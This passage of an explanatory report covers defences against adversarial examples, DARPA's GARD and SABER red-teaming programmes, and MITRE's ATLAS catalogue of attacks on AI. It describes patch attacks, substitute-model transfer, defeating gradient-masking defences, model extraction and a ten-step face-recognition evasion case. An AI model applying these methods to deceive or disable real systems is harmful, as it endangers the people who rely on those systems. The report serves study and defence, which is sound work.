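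The attack usually applies the method of Goodfellow and his co-authors repeatedly, in several small steps. With ten steps, each adjustment of the weights takes about eleven times as much computing as in ordinary training. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Xu, Szyller and colleagues, 2024) likewise estimates that defences with some record of success typically increase the computing needed for training or use at least tenfold.

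The simple tank detector described earlier shows what the model learns. It added up small contributions from 10,000 pixels, and changes of 0.02 to each pixel cut its score from 1.2 to −0.8. Suppose 2,000 of those pixels, around the turret and tracks, supply 0.9 of the original 1.2. A model that ignores all the others starts at 0.9, and the same attack can remove only 0.02 × 0.01 × 2,000 = 0.4, so the score stays at 0.5 and the model still detects a tank. But ignoring the other pixels discards some real evidence, so the model may miss a half-hidden tank that the old one would have just detected. Draper described the same trade-off in his interview, saying that a more robust system is a little less accurate.

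In 2019, DARPA called adversarial training promising but said it was slow and protected only against the kind of change the trainers had chosen. A model trained to withstand tiny changes to every pixel may still fail when a patch makes big changes to a few pixels.

### Certified robustness

A model that has withstood every attack its developers tried may still fail against one they didn't think of. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change to the input smaller than a certain size can alter the model's answer. One well-known method is randomised smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved a precise guarantee in 2019.

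The defender makes, say, 1,000 copies of a picture and adds different random noise to each. The model classifies every copy, and the most common answer wins. Let σ (sigma) be the typical size of the noise on each pixel, and p the share of noisy copies that the model labels "tank". The winning answer will then stay "tank" for any altered picture within a distance R of the original:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

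Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so 90% becomes 1.28. The distance between two pictures is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each pixel. The guarantee works because a small change to the picture shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the vote can't change much.

With σ = 0.25 and p = 90%, R is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. An attacker who moves the picture half that distance can cut the vote for "tank" to 74% at worst, and has to go beyond 0.32 to bring it below half. (The defender can only estimate p from a sample, so in practice the guarantee comes with a small chance of error.)

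In a picture of 10,000 pixels, a distance of 0.32 allows a change of only 0.0032 to each pixel, which is less than one step on the 256-step brightness scale. The attack on the tank detector lies at a distance of 2. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a distance of 1, so this guarantee wouldn't cover that change, let alone a patch. Stronger noise increases R but makes the copies harder to recognise. Other certified methods do cover patches. In one, the model classifies many narrow strips of the picture separately, and a patch can change only the votes of the strips it touches.

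The guarantee also applies to wrong answers, so if the model mistakes a tank for a barn, smoothing makes "barn" hard to change. Smoothing also takes a lot of computation. A drone that processes 30 frames a second would have to run the model 30,000 times a second to check 1,000 copies of each frame.

### Why the attacker must know the defence

A defence often looks effective against attacks that its makers computed for an undefended model. An enemy who learns of the defence will compute a new attack that takes it into account. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification*, a 2020 survey, tests without such adaptive attackers are therefore of very limited use.

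JPEG compression, for example, rounds numbers off, so a slight change to a pixel often makes no difference to the loss, and the gradient doesn't show the attacker which way to change it. The attack fails, and the defender may conclude that the model is robust. But the attacker can compress the picture when calculating the loss, then calculate the gradient as if there were no compression. This works well enough because a pixel that is brighter before compression is usually brighter afterwards.

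Xu and colleagues applied this trick to a printer and a camera, which also distort pictures. They printed six pictures on an office laser printer and photographed them with a phone, and an image classifier recognised five. After an ordinary attack that changed no pixel by more than four brightness steps, the classifier recognised three. When the researchers repeatedly printed, photographed and adjusted the pattern, it recognised none. This suggests that defenders shouldn't count on poor printing to protect them. But the test used only six pictures, all flat prints at close range, so it doesn't overturn RAND's finding that patches stopped working above about 30 metres.

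Expert reviewers can miss weak defences. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) describes an attack that reduced a model's accuracy to 0% despite a defence that a top security conference had accepted. The paper calls the defence "obviously insecure". It also notes that researchers publish hundreds of defences every year, far more than anyone is likely to test so thoroughly by hand. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether AI agents can break published defences on their own. If agents become good at this, both defenders and attackers will find out sooner which defences are worthless.

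GARD's ban on inventing new attacks partly conflicts with this need. But the testbed team could adapt published attacks to each test, and some tests include adaptive attackers.

### Armory and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox

The programme built its public tools around two pieces of software. One is the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a free library of attacks and defences for people who build models. IBM released it in 2018. According to VentureBeat's *When is ART useful*, IBM gave it to the Linux Foundation in 2020 and developed it further under GARD. A developer can use ART to attack a model, add a defence and attack it again. It covers evasion, poisoning, model theft and attempts to recover training data. Cankurt (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)*, counts more than 55 attacks and 30 defences.

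Armory, from Two Six Technologies, is for people testing models that someone else may have built. The user writes a file naming the model, data, attack and defence, and Armory runs the test and reports the scores. Since the parts are interchangeable, two teams can test their defences under the same conditions. Armory's *Scenarios* include identifying speakers, following pedestrians through a simulated city and finding backdoors in poisoned training data.

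The programme also released practice material. DARPA (2021) describes "test dummies" from Google Research, which are defences with known flaws. Researchers can practise finding these flaws before they judge their own work.

### What the evaluations found

RAND left decoys for future work, but a MITRE team had already tested computer-generated ones. In *APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019), the team designed 60 patches to make detectors report objects that weren't there, such as a person or a suitcase. Twenty volunteers photographed the printed patches in public places, and their 1,011 pictures became one of GARD's public datasets.

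When the team digitally inserted patches computed for the detector being tested, the three detectors reported the intended object 23–50% of the time. With printed patches, the rate fell to 3–17%. The detectors reported some object, though not always the intended one, at 17–38% of all the printed patches. Printing and lighting explain only part of the drop. The photographed patches were also smaller, filling about 2% of the picture compared with 5–25% for the digital ones, and larger patches worked better.

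Braunegg and colleagues also trained a program to detect the patches, using digitally inserted examples. It flagged real patches with high precision, but the team doubted it would work as well against new kinds of attack.

Armory's developers published reference scores for many tests, usually with JPEG compression as the defence. The table shows four of them, from Armory's *xView Object Detection Baseline Evaluation* (2021) and *So2Sat Multimodal Image Classification Baseline Evaluation*, and a results page for its simulated scenes. The last column applies DARPA's main formula to those figures. Scores are mean average precision in the first three rows and accuracy in the fourth.

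| Test | Clean | Attacked | Clean, with JPEG | Attacked, with JPEG | DARPA's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objects in overhead pictures, patch of 75 × 75 pixels | 28% | 7% | 23% | 9% | 0.11 |
| Simulated scenes, false-alarm test | 74% | 32% | 61% | 41% | 0.21 |
| Simulated scenes, disappearance test | 74% | 63% | 56% | 42% | −1.9 |
| Type of terrain, from radar and optical images | 58% | 0% | 56% | 0% | 0 |

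All four results are below DARPA's first-year target of 0.3. In the disappearance test, the defence harmed performance more than the attack did. In another test, Armory's *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation*, digitally inserted patches made the detector report the attacker's chosen object 99% of the time, with or without compression.

The scores for the simulated scenes probably overstate how well JPEG compression protects the detector, because they come from the weaker of two attacks. The stronger one cut the undefended detector's score from 74% to 1% or less. Armory's developers couldn't run it against the defended detector because their version of JPEG blocked the calculation of the gradient, an obstacle that an adaptive attacker knows how to get around.

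The fourth row bears on RAND's hope that sensor fusion would defeat most attacks. The model combined radar and optical images, and an attack on 5% of the image from either sensor alone reduced its accuracy to zero. The attacker edited the data digitally, which is much easier than altering a real radar echo. Still, the result shows that a second sensor does not help if one corrupted input can determine the software's answer. Fusion did better in the simulated scenes. When the detector also measured depth, it scored 20% in the false-alarm test and 55% in the disappearance test under the stronger attack, even though the attacker altered both inputs.

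These figures are for simple reference defences, which the teams were supposed to beat. DARPA does not appear to have published how the teams' own defences scored against its targets, so outsiders cannot tell whether the programme met those targets.

### What the Pentagon received

Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD, said on March 27, 2024 that the programme had built "state-of-the-art defenses" (CSIS, *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD*, 2024). He said the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which spreads AI through the US military, had received some of GARD's tools and capabilities. He mentioned new algorithms, some developed with Google researchers, and open-source tools that CDAO could adapt to military needs.

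By then the programme was closing. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, the Pentagon requested $10 million for it in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025. CDAO's test tools now include HEART, a selection of ART's methods that helps testers find weaknesses in Defense Department models but does not fix them. HEART may or may not derive from the 2024 handover.

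### Draper's case for openness

Draper wanted machine learning to improve the way cryptography had. In DARPA's 2021 announcement of the tools, he said that cryptographers had made their methods better by letting everyone try to break them.

In his later interview he added that civilian systems need good defences too, because an enemy could paralyse a city by making its self-driving cars crash, without touching a military target. Software also crosses borders, and making an American program safe does little good if it depends on an unsafe foreign one. Armed forces have a direct stake in civilian defences because they buy commercial AI. NATO's David van Weel warned that buying it may have unforeseen consequences, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*.

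The comparison with cryptography is only partly convincing. A good cipher stays safe when everyone knows the method, because the key is secret. The closest equivalent in machine learning is the model's weights, but RAND's classifier fell to 18% accuracy even when the attacker knew nothing about it. Public testing has also left cryptographers with ciphers that have survived decades of attack, whereas in machine learning it has mostly exposed failures. Draper acknowledged part of this, saying that cryptographers can state how much security a longer key adds and that his own field had no equivalent. Openness is still useful for exposing bad defences, but it can't be expected to produce good ones as reliably as it does in cryptography.

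Open tools also help attackers. An enemy can download ART, a public detector and any published defence, compute adversarial patches against them and hope the patches also fool the real target.

For a capable state, the tools probably save time more than they provide new knowledge. Muppidi (2018), announcing ART for IBM, observed that most earlier libraries already offered collections of attacks but lacked defences. GARD then used only published attacks. Less skilled groups gain more from ready-made code.

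Defenders benefit from the tests only if they act on the results. Draper hoped that whenever a new attack appeared, someone would write a defence for ART and everyone else would download it. That could work for a carmaker that updates its software every month, but it works less well for a weapon that rarely receives updates, or for an attack that nobody knows how to stop. In either case, a military might prefer to keep the weakness secret.

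### Robustness in 2025 and 2026

Draper told interviewers that he didn't expect any single defence to be "perfect forever", and none has appeared. Xu and colleagues wrote in late 2024 that no computationally efficient defence was in wide use. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) finds that defences for detectors, the models that matter most for targeting, lag behind those for simple classifiers. It attributes this to the lack of a standard test, which makes it nearly impossible to compare methods properly.

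Armory was supposed to provide such a test. According to a copy of its documentation in Ecosyste.ms' *armory-testbed*, Two Six has since retired the original version and moved the work to a successor for general users. ART has remained active, and a version released in July 2025 supports more recent detectors.

Researchers are still building the shared resources that Winter and colleagues want. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) introduces a dataset of 94 types of patch, computed with 13 attack methods against 11 detectors. It reports that training on this dataset improves defences even against unfamiliar attacks. However, a fixed dataset cannot replace an attacker who adapts. *ARMOR* (2026) proposes a form of adversarial training for aerial detectors when pictures are scarce, as they usually are for an enemy's newest vehicles.

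GARD did not cover military systems. DARPA turned to them in March 2025, when *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) presented a new programme to potential contractors.

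## SABER: the Pentagon's team for attacking military AI

DARPA is paying contractors to attack AI under SABER, a programme whose name refers to securing it. Earlier, GARD tested defences on public data. SABER's targets, according to DARPA's web page *SABER*, are self-driving ground and air systems that US forces could deploy within one to three years. DARPA first announced the programme on January 29, 2025, in *Future Program* (2025), and asked for proposals that March. Nathaniel Bastian, an Army lieutenant colonel, manages it.

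The attackers form a red team, a group authorised to attack its own side's system to find weaknesses. The Pentagon has long used red teams against its computer networks, and its rules call for testing to end with a mock enemy attack on the system in realistic conditions. Bastian told bidders that nothing equivalent existed for AI. The Pentagon had no suitable tools or testing ground, no worked-out tactics, and no guidelines for certifying an AI red team.

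He hypothesizes that a red team with the newest tools and tactics can assess a battlefield AI system more effectively than one without them. The tools include printed patches and other physical objects, computed attacks on models, hacking, and electronic warfare. Electronic warfare uses radio waves, light or other radiation to interfere with sensors and signals.

Put that way, the hypothesis is hard to disprove, since better tools rarely make a team worse. It will also be hard to confirm. Under the published plan, the red team attacks once with existing tools, then again with new ones, and compares the results. It will know the target better the second time, so some of any improvement will come from practice, and the plan has no second team working without the new tools for comparison.

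SABER covers models that interpret data, such as detectors, but not those that generate text or pictures. In an interview for SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian said industry was already red-teaming large language models but was not looking at how older kinds of machine learning behave inside battlefield systems.

### Effects, vectors and kill chains

In his call for proposals, Bastian defines an **AI attack effect** as the harm done when an attacker manipulates a system's output and so degrades or disables the system. An **AI attack vector** is the method of causing that harm, such as an object placed in the scene, a hack that changes the model's weights, or interference with a sensor. An **AI kill chain** is a sequence of steps, using one or more vectors, that ends in an attack effect.

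An attack belongs in SABER if it disrupts the AI, whatever method it uses. The red team may hack into a vehicle and alter its model so that it steers badly, but it is not allowed to take over the steering directly, because that would work just as well on a vehicle with no AI. This rule is slightly looser than the strict definition of counter-AI. Interfering with a camera until the detector fails would count for SABER, even if the same interference would blind a human driver.

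The slides for bidders mark eight places where an attacker could intervene in a typical system, from the environment where an army collects its training images, through the database and the model, to the live sensor feed. Academic papers usually start near the end of this chain, with an attacker who already has the model's weights and controls its input.

The earlier steps can greatly change the result. Suppose a patch computed from the real weights works 90% of the time, but the red team steals the weights in only 40% of attempts and gets the patch into the right place in 50%. The whole chain then succeeds 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 18% of the time. Bastian therefore treats published results as an upper bound on what attacks can do in the field. But RAND's secrecy experiment suggests that a team that fails at the hardest step, stealing the weights, might still do well with a substitute model.

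### Three teams

Contractors develop the attack techniques, and one company combines them into one toolkit. The owners of the vehicles and drones, who already work on other government research projects, lend their systems and act as the blue team, or defenders. A government team carries out the attacks with the contractors' help. DARPA planned to draw the team's members from national laboratories, university-affiliated research centres and similar bodies.

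The government team also designs each exercise and measures the outcome. Unlike GARD, SABER doesn't separate builders from evaluators on the attacking side. The same people help develop the attacks, deliver them and estimate the harm. That may be practical for a small classified programme, but it gives outsiders less reason to trust the figures.

### The ground vehicle and the drone

The programme has two nine-month exercises. Each includes four tests of about a week, in months one, three, six and nine. In the first test the red team uses only existing tools, which sets a baseline. DARPA told bidders to budget for four trips to Seattle and four to West Point, New York.

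In the ground vehicle exercise, a vehicle drives itself across rough terrain to a set destination while the red team tries to lower its average speed. The vehicle will probably carry ordinary and thermal cameras, GPS, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its software locates the vehicle, labels its surroundings and builds a three-dimensional map. From these it estimates which ground the vehicle can cross and how certain that estimate is. The red team attacks the mapping and labelling to disrupt the planning that depends on them. The attack can succeed without causing a crash, because a vehicle designed to drive cautiously will slow down when its estimate of the ground ahead is less certain.

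In the drone exercise, a rotary-wing aircraft flies scouting or strike missions, and the red team tries to make them fail. The drone will probably have only an ordinary camera and a thermal one. Its developers are adding autonomy so it can finish a mission after jamming cuts it off from its pilot.

RAND expected sensor fusion to defeat most attacks but didn't test this. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), a list of about 100 answers to bidders, says the red team will have to consider effects on several sensors. The vehicle in these tests has at least five kinds of sensor and the drone has two, so comparing their results may give some indication of how much the extra sensors help. The comparison can't settle the question, because a ground vehicle on a predictable route and a drone that can approach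 from any direction differ in too many other ways.

The other question is whether poisoned data ever reaches the model, as the red-star plan assumed it does. One bidder asked whether the blue team would definitely retrain its model on data that the red team had poisoned. DARPA replied that it would test poisoned data but guaranteed nothing. Finding that an attack failed because the blue team never used the data would be useful, and laboratory studies of poisoning rarely produce that result.

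DARPA also plans to vary how conspicuous the attacks are. It will take into account their effect on the decisions of a person supervising the machine, who may notice a crude patch that the software doesn't detect.

### How much the attackers know

Under the call for proposals, the red team starts without passwords, weights or preinstalled backdoors, and has to gain its own access. DARPA later told bidders that it would also supply information about the target at four named levels of access, to see how much difference each level makes. Bastian (2022), in *Evaluating the Resiliency of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, a talk given while he was at the Army Cyber Institute, had defined all of them except grey-box, which usually means partial knowledge.

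| Level | What the attacker has | How an enemy might come to have it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White-box | The model's internals, including its weights | Breaking into the developer's files |
| Grey-box | Part of that, such as the design without the weights | Recognising a public model that the developer adapted |
| Black-box | The ability to submit inputs and see the outputs | Capturing a sealed device that contains the model |
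| Hidden-box | Only assumptions about the model | Guessing from how the other side conducts surveillance |

RAND's black-box attacker could not query the model and had none of its data, so SABER would call it a hidden-box attacker. The terms are not consistent even within Bastian's slides, one of which uses "black-box" for an attacker with no information about the target.

That slide introduces a test on face recognition. The attacker's substitute model differed from the target in design and had learned from other photographs. Attacks computed on the substitute, using the method of Goodfellow and his co-authors, still did substantial damage to the target's performance across 100,000 pairs of pictures. Because the attacker altered the pictures digitally, the test is evidence that attacks transfer between models but not that they work outdoors. SABER is supposed to find out whether the same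 attack can do both.

### Scoring the red team

DARPA measures success with a single number, the AI Red Team Effectiveness metric (ARTE):

ARTE = 1 / (θP·P + θT·T + θC·C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one, so a vehicle that slows from 20 to 12 kilometres an hour has a P of 0.6. T is the time the red team needs to create and deliver the attack, and C is the cost. DARPA scales both to between 0 and 1. The three θs (thetas) set how much P, T and C each count, and they add up to 1. A more harmful, quicker or cheaper attack makes the bottom of the fraction smaller and the score higher. DARPA wants the score to exceed the baseline by 10% in month three of each exercise, 20% in month six and 40% in month nine.

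Suppose performance has a weight of 0.5, time and cost have weights of 0.25 each, and P, T and C are all 0.6 in the baseline test. The score is 1 / 0.6 = 1.67, and the month-nine target is 2.33. The red team could reach the target either by slowing the vehicle from 12 kilometres an hour to about 5, or by leaving its speed at 12 and cutting the attack's time and cost by 57% each. An outsider told only that the score had risen by 40% couldn't tell which had happened.

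With these weights, the team would do better by not attacking. P would then be 1 and both T and C would be 0, for a score of 1 / 0.5 = 2, which is 20% above the baseline and exactly the month-six target. DARPA would be unlikely to accept this as an attack, and it can avoid the problem by giving performance most of the weight. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, doing nothing scores 1.25, while the baseline attack still scores 1.67. The score therefore means little without the weights, and DARPA may use different ones for the vehicle and the drone. DARPA says it designed the metric to bring out a range of workable trade-offs instead of one best attack.

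Including time and cost is useful because, if SABER's teams record both for each attack, they will have the figures to check RAND's claim that simple methods are cheaper.

Unlike GARD's scores, which rewarded better defences, ARTE rises only when attacks get better. If the blue team repaired every weakness found in month three, the red team's month-six target would be harder to reach. The slides describe 1/ARTE as a proxy for security risk, but it falls as attacks improve, so a low value would indicate high risk.

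### Contracts and results

DARPA had told bidders to expect a start in early November 2025, but the first known contracts began three months later. An award notice for Bastian's programme records $3,888,370 for the defence company BAE Systems on February 1, 2026. Lockheed Martin's contract runs from the same day to January 31, 2028, and is worth up to $4,699,075, according to HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* (2026), an entry in a contract database. The entry also records 51 bids. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

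The three awards total about $12.6 million, a little more than the Pentagon requested for GARD in fiscal 2024 alone. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported in March that DARPA might award more. The agency does not appear to have named the company that will build the toolkit.

If DARPA counts its 24 months from February 2026, the ground-vehicle exercise began in June and three of its four tests should have taken place by the end of November. The drone exercise would take place between March and November 2027. DARPA does not appear to have published any results.

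In its call for proposals, DARPA asked for attack techniques and the toolkit to deliver them, but the public descriptions of these contracts stress protection. Kitware's announcement opens with techniques "to protect against advanced adversarial attacks" and only later explains that the company is leading the development of such attacks. The trade magazine's headline describes Lockheed Martin and BAE as defending military AI, and both companies may well contribute to its defence eventually.

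### What DARPA told bidders about defence

One bidder asked whether SABER wanted only attack methods or also vulnerability evaluation and defence. DARPA answered that it was interested in vulnerability assessment but "not interested in defense". Another asked about making the blue team's systems more robust. DARPA said this was out of scope, but that sharing feedback with the blue team "certainly will happen".

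DARPA gave these answers because bidders wanted to know what it would pay them for, and it was separating the job of finding faults from the job of repairing them. Other fields also separate these jobs, partly because people who must fix a fault have a reason not to find it. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) cites NIST's definition of a red team, which aims to improve security by showing what successful attacks can do and which defences work. In the same article, Bastian said that US troops "deserve to know the AI they're using is secure and resilient". He told SIGNAL Media that the Army needed this kind of testing before it could deploy self-driving vehicles alongside soldiers on a large scale, for example to carry supplies or evacuate the wounded.

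The choice of targets fits this reading, because a programme meant mainly to produce weapons would have little reason to spend 18 of its 24 months attacking American vehicles and drones. The Pentagon's office for operational testing is also among the partners that DARPA expects to take over the results.

Still, a red team improves security only if somebody acts on its findings. SABER's public plan provides for feedback, but it doesn't require contractors to find remedies, and it sets no deadline for repairs and no target for how well the blue team's systems should resist attack by the end. Bastian's 2022 talk, by contrast, presented the assessment of a military AI system as a process that ended in recommended defences. One system analysed public information for influence operations, and attackers could disguise text from it by misspelling or swapping words. Bastian reported that spell-checking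 reduced these attacks by 74% and adversarial training reduced them by 83%.

The blue teams may make the repairs themselves, since they have their own budgets and good reason to want a vehicle that works. A demonstration that a printed sheet can stop it in a field would be hard to ignore. But GARD's published reference tests showed that nobody has a good remedy for some attacks. In those cases, the vehicle's owners would learn from the feedback about a danger they could only avoid or accept.

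### One toolkit for testing and for attack

A tool that makes an American drone fail its mission might do the same to a foreign one. When a bidder asked whether a proposal could include ways of attacking "adversarial" AI-enabled drones, DARPA said this was "certainly within scope". "Adversarial" most naturally means belonging to an enemy, but the bidder may have meant a test drone playing the enemy, since both exercises use American systems. DARPA's one-sentence answer is therefore only weak evidence that the tools are also meant for enemy drones, though it did not limit them to American systems.

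The toolkit's usefulness in war would depend on how much information its attacks require about the target. The owner of a system can give testers its weights, while an army facing a foreign drone will usually have to guess. A toolkit that worked only in white-box tests, where the attacker has full access to the model, would therefore be of little use against an enemy. But DARPA wants bidders with experience of grey-box, black-box and hidden-box attacks, and a toolkit that still works when the team knows little about its target. DARPA needs these to imitate a realistic enemy, and US forces would need them to attack someone else's AI.

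DARPA also prefers attacks that work on many kinds of system. It told bidders that effectiveness in the field mattered more than mathematical guarantees. Its slides describe an eventual software agent that would use information about a system to recommend attack techniques. Such an agent would help a tester who has to assess a new vehicle every month, and a military planner in much the same way.

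Not everything would carry over. An attack tuned to one vehicle's model may fail against a model trained on different data, and a kill chain that starts inside an American network could not be repeated abroad without separate spying. The printing methods, the software for computing patterns and the knowledge of what works in rain or glare would be easier to reuse.

Some of the agencies expected to receive SABER's results have duties beyond defence. The programme's solicitation notice describes the toolkit as a resource for future AI red teams across the Pentagon and the wider US government. DARPA listed US Cyber Command, which defends military networks and attacks foreign ones, among the expected adopters. In a later interview, Bastian added the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications and protects American ones. He also explained which parts of a system someone would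 have to consider to "defeat or protect" it. Organisations that could use SABER's tools in war are expected to have them, but this does not amount to a plan to do so. Public programme documents neither announce such a plan nor rule one out.

American officials had combined the two purposes well before SABER. Breaking Defense (2019) quoted Mike Kramer, an AI expert and former Marine, telling a special operations conference that enemy autonomy was "an attack surface". Nextgov's *DARPA Wants Tech That Can Trick Computer Vision* (2020) reported that DARPA was seeking ways to disrupt machine vision without knowing how it was built or trained. The agency's stated reason was that understanding such attacks would lead to more robust systems.

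DSIAC's *Defense Systems Digest* (2022), a newsletter from a Pentagon-sponsored information centre, describes a 2022 inquiry about which kinds of camouflage and deception work against an enemy's automatic target recognition. The inquirer was trying to field robust target recognition for American use, and also thought it critical to develop ways of hiding from the same kind of system used by a strong opponent. These aims are compatible, but when both armies' detectors share a weakness, the inquirer would want it fixed only in the American ones.

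### Who may learn the results

SABER is much less open than GARD. Its work runs from unclassified up to Secret, the middle of the three main US classification levels, and everyone who takes part in the exercises needs a clearance. DARPA must review and approve all publications, including those by university subcontractors. Only eligible bidders could get the guide that sets out which facts are secret, and they had to request it.

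Some secrecy is easy to justify. Soldiers may be using these vehicles within three years, and if a report on how to stop the vehicles were public, an enemy would read it before every vehicle was repaired.

DARPA also excluded techniques classified above Secret from the program's scope but invited bidders to mention their experience with them, which suggests it expected some bidders to have worked on more sensitive attacks. The limit may help defenders, because more of the engineers who maintain military vehicles are cleared to read Secret reports than Top Secret ones.

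People outside the programme whose systems share a weakness are the least likely to hear of it. If the red team finds a pattern that defeats a widely used public detector, the vehicle's owners will get feedback, but a carmaker using the same detector may not. DARPA doesn't mention disclosure to outside makers in its answers to bidders. A contractor would need the agency's permission to warn one by publishing the finding.

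## MITRE ATLAS: a public catalogue of attacks on AI

A carmaker that receives no information from SABER can still look up known attacks in ATLAS, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems. MITRE runs this free online catalogue, and its researchers designed the APRICOT decoy patches. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes MITRE as a non-profit that operates several research centres for the US government.

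ATLAS copies the layout of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of how intruders break into computer networks. ATT&CK gives each method a name and a number, so that two companies investigating the same intruder can compare their findings. MITRE (2026) describes it as a "common language" for defenders. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 227 techniques for business networks alone in the October version of ATT&CK.

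ATT&CK was not designed for attacks on the model itself. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide for security analysts, describes one such attack from 2020. Microsoft's red team queried an internal model for allocating cloud resources until the team could build a working copy. The team then found inputs that the copy handled wrongly and used them to make the real model approve requests it should have refused. MITRE, Microsoft and others started a catalogue of such attacks in October 2020, and MITRE relaunched it as ATLAS in June 2021.

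### Tactics, techniques, mitigations and case studies

A **tactic** is the attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as getting into a system. A **technique** is a way of achieving that goal, and a **mitigation** is a measure that prevents or detects the technique. A **case study** describes one attack as a series of techniques.

*MITRE ATLAS* shows how attackers' tactics, techniques and mitigations connect. For example, the tactic Discovery includes the technique Discover AI Model Family, which means finding out what general type of model the target is. One mitigation is to combine several models. A technique can have several mitigations, each of which may also apply to other techniques.

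Fourteen of the 16 tactics in ATLAS come from ATT&CK, because an intruder trying to reach an AI system behaves much like any other intruder. The two new tactics are AI Model Access, which ranges from sending the model queries to having a copy of its weights, and AI Attack Staging, which includes training a substitute model and computing a deceptive pattern. Describing a full attack often requires entries from both catalogues, but the links between them are incomplete. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) found explicit cross-references to ATLAS for only 33 of the 333 ATT&CK techniques it examined.

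The table shows how the catalogue has grown. The first two rows come from MITRE (2021) and MITRE's *Updates* (2025). The third combines totals from the training body EC-Council with AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), which copies details from MITRE's data file.

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | – | 13 |
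| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| May 2026 | 16 | 101 | 69 | 35 | 57 |

The July release in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has the same modification date as the May one, so the totals probably hadn't changed.

### An attack on face recognition in ten steps

In 2020 MITRE's AI red team tried to make a commercial face-identification service give a wrong answer that the team had chosen. PromptRiskDB's copy of the ATLAS record, *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures*, divides the attack into ten steps under seven tactics.

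Reconnaissance, Initial Access and Discovery account for one step each. The team had to learn about the service, get into it and find out how it was set up. It got in with a valid account, without hacking. Two steps come under AI Model Access and two under Resource Development, the tactic for building or acquiring what an attack needs.

Most of the machine learning is in the two steps under AI Attack Staging. The team used a substitute model to compute a pattern meant to keep working when the angle or light changed, like RAND's Jeep patches. In the last step, under Impact, the printed pattern made the real service misidentify people, so the attack had transferred from the substitute to the target.

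The record omits the service's name, and the final step is listed as successful without a success rate. A defender could intervene at several points, such as by checking who opens an account or watching for unusual queries, but can't tell from the record how often the attack would work. The record gives an attacker the plan, but the attacker would still have to compute the pattern.

The case study links to a technique called Physical Countermeasures. PromptRiskDB's *Physical Countermeasures* lists computed patterns on stickers or T-shirts, disguises, decoys, and laser pointers and light bulbs aimed at sensors. Only some of these are strictly counter-AI, because a laser pointer can dazzle an ordinary camera too. The number of techniques in ATLAS is therefore not a count of ways to exploit machine learning. PromptRiskDB lists no mitigation for this technique, but its copy may be incomplete,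 because it lists no tactic either.

### Three grades of evidence

In September 2025 MITRE added a grade to each technique, which it calls "technique maturity":

- **Feasible**: the technique has worked in research.
- **Demonstrated**: it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- **Realised**: a real attacker has used it in an actual incident.

MITRE's release notes from that month give totals for techniques and case studies but none for the grades.

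A grade applies to a technique in general, whatever system the attacker used it on. A technique with the top grade, "realised", has been used in a real attack on some AI system, but it may not work against a military one. MITRE (2023) describes an attack on a foreign tax authority's face-recognition system that caused losses of more than $77 million. That attack would make evasion "realised" under MITRE's definition, yet RAND's team could not use printed patterns to hide a Jeep from a drone.

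The lowest grade, "feasible", can understate a technique's use. An army might already be using the technique in secret, and the grade would change only after someone published the incident. If SABER's red team stops a self-driving vehicle with a new attack, the result will meet the definition of "demonstrated", but MITRE can't add it to the public catalogue unless DARPA agrees to release it.

### What ATLAS can show about military AI

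MITRE and outside guides tend to highlight civilian case studies. These include attacks on malware filters, the tax authority, and Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned abusive language from its users in 2016 and lasted about a day. MITRE doesn't count military cases separately in its release notes.

Even if none of the 57 case studies concerned a military system, that would be weak evidence that nobody had attacked one. Suppose enemies had attacked military AI 20 times, and each attack had a 2% chance of reaching the catalogue. The chance that none appeared would be 0.98 to the power of 20, or 67%. The 2% is a guess, but armies have equally strong reasons to hide the successful attacks they suffer and those they carry out.

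Civilian records have a milder form of this problem. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a separate list of attacks carried out with AI, warns that its counts show what people noticed and wrote up rather than what happened. Of its 289 incidents, 201 have only one independent publisher. A military case in ATLAS would be useful evidence that such an attack is possible, but the number of cases is no basis for estimating how common the attacks are.

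### Language models and agents

Most recent additions to ATLAS concern language models and agents (programs that use a language model to take actions such as sending email or running code). The catalogue gained 20 case studies in the four years to September 2025, then 24 in the next eight months.

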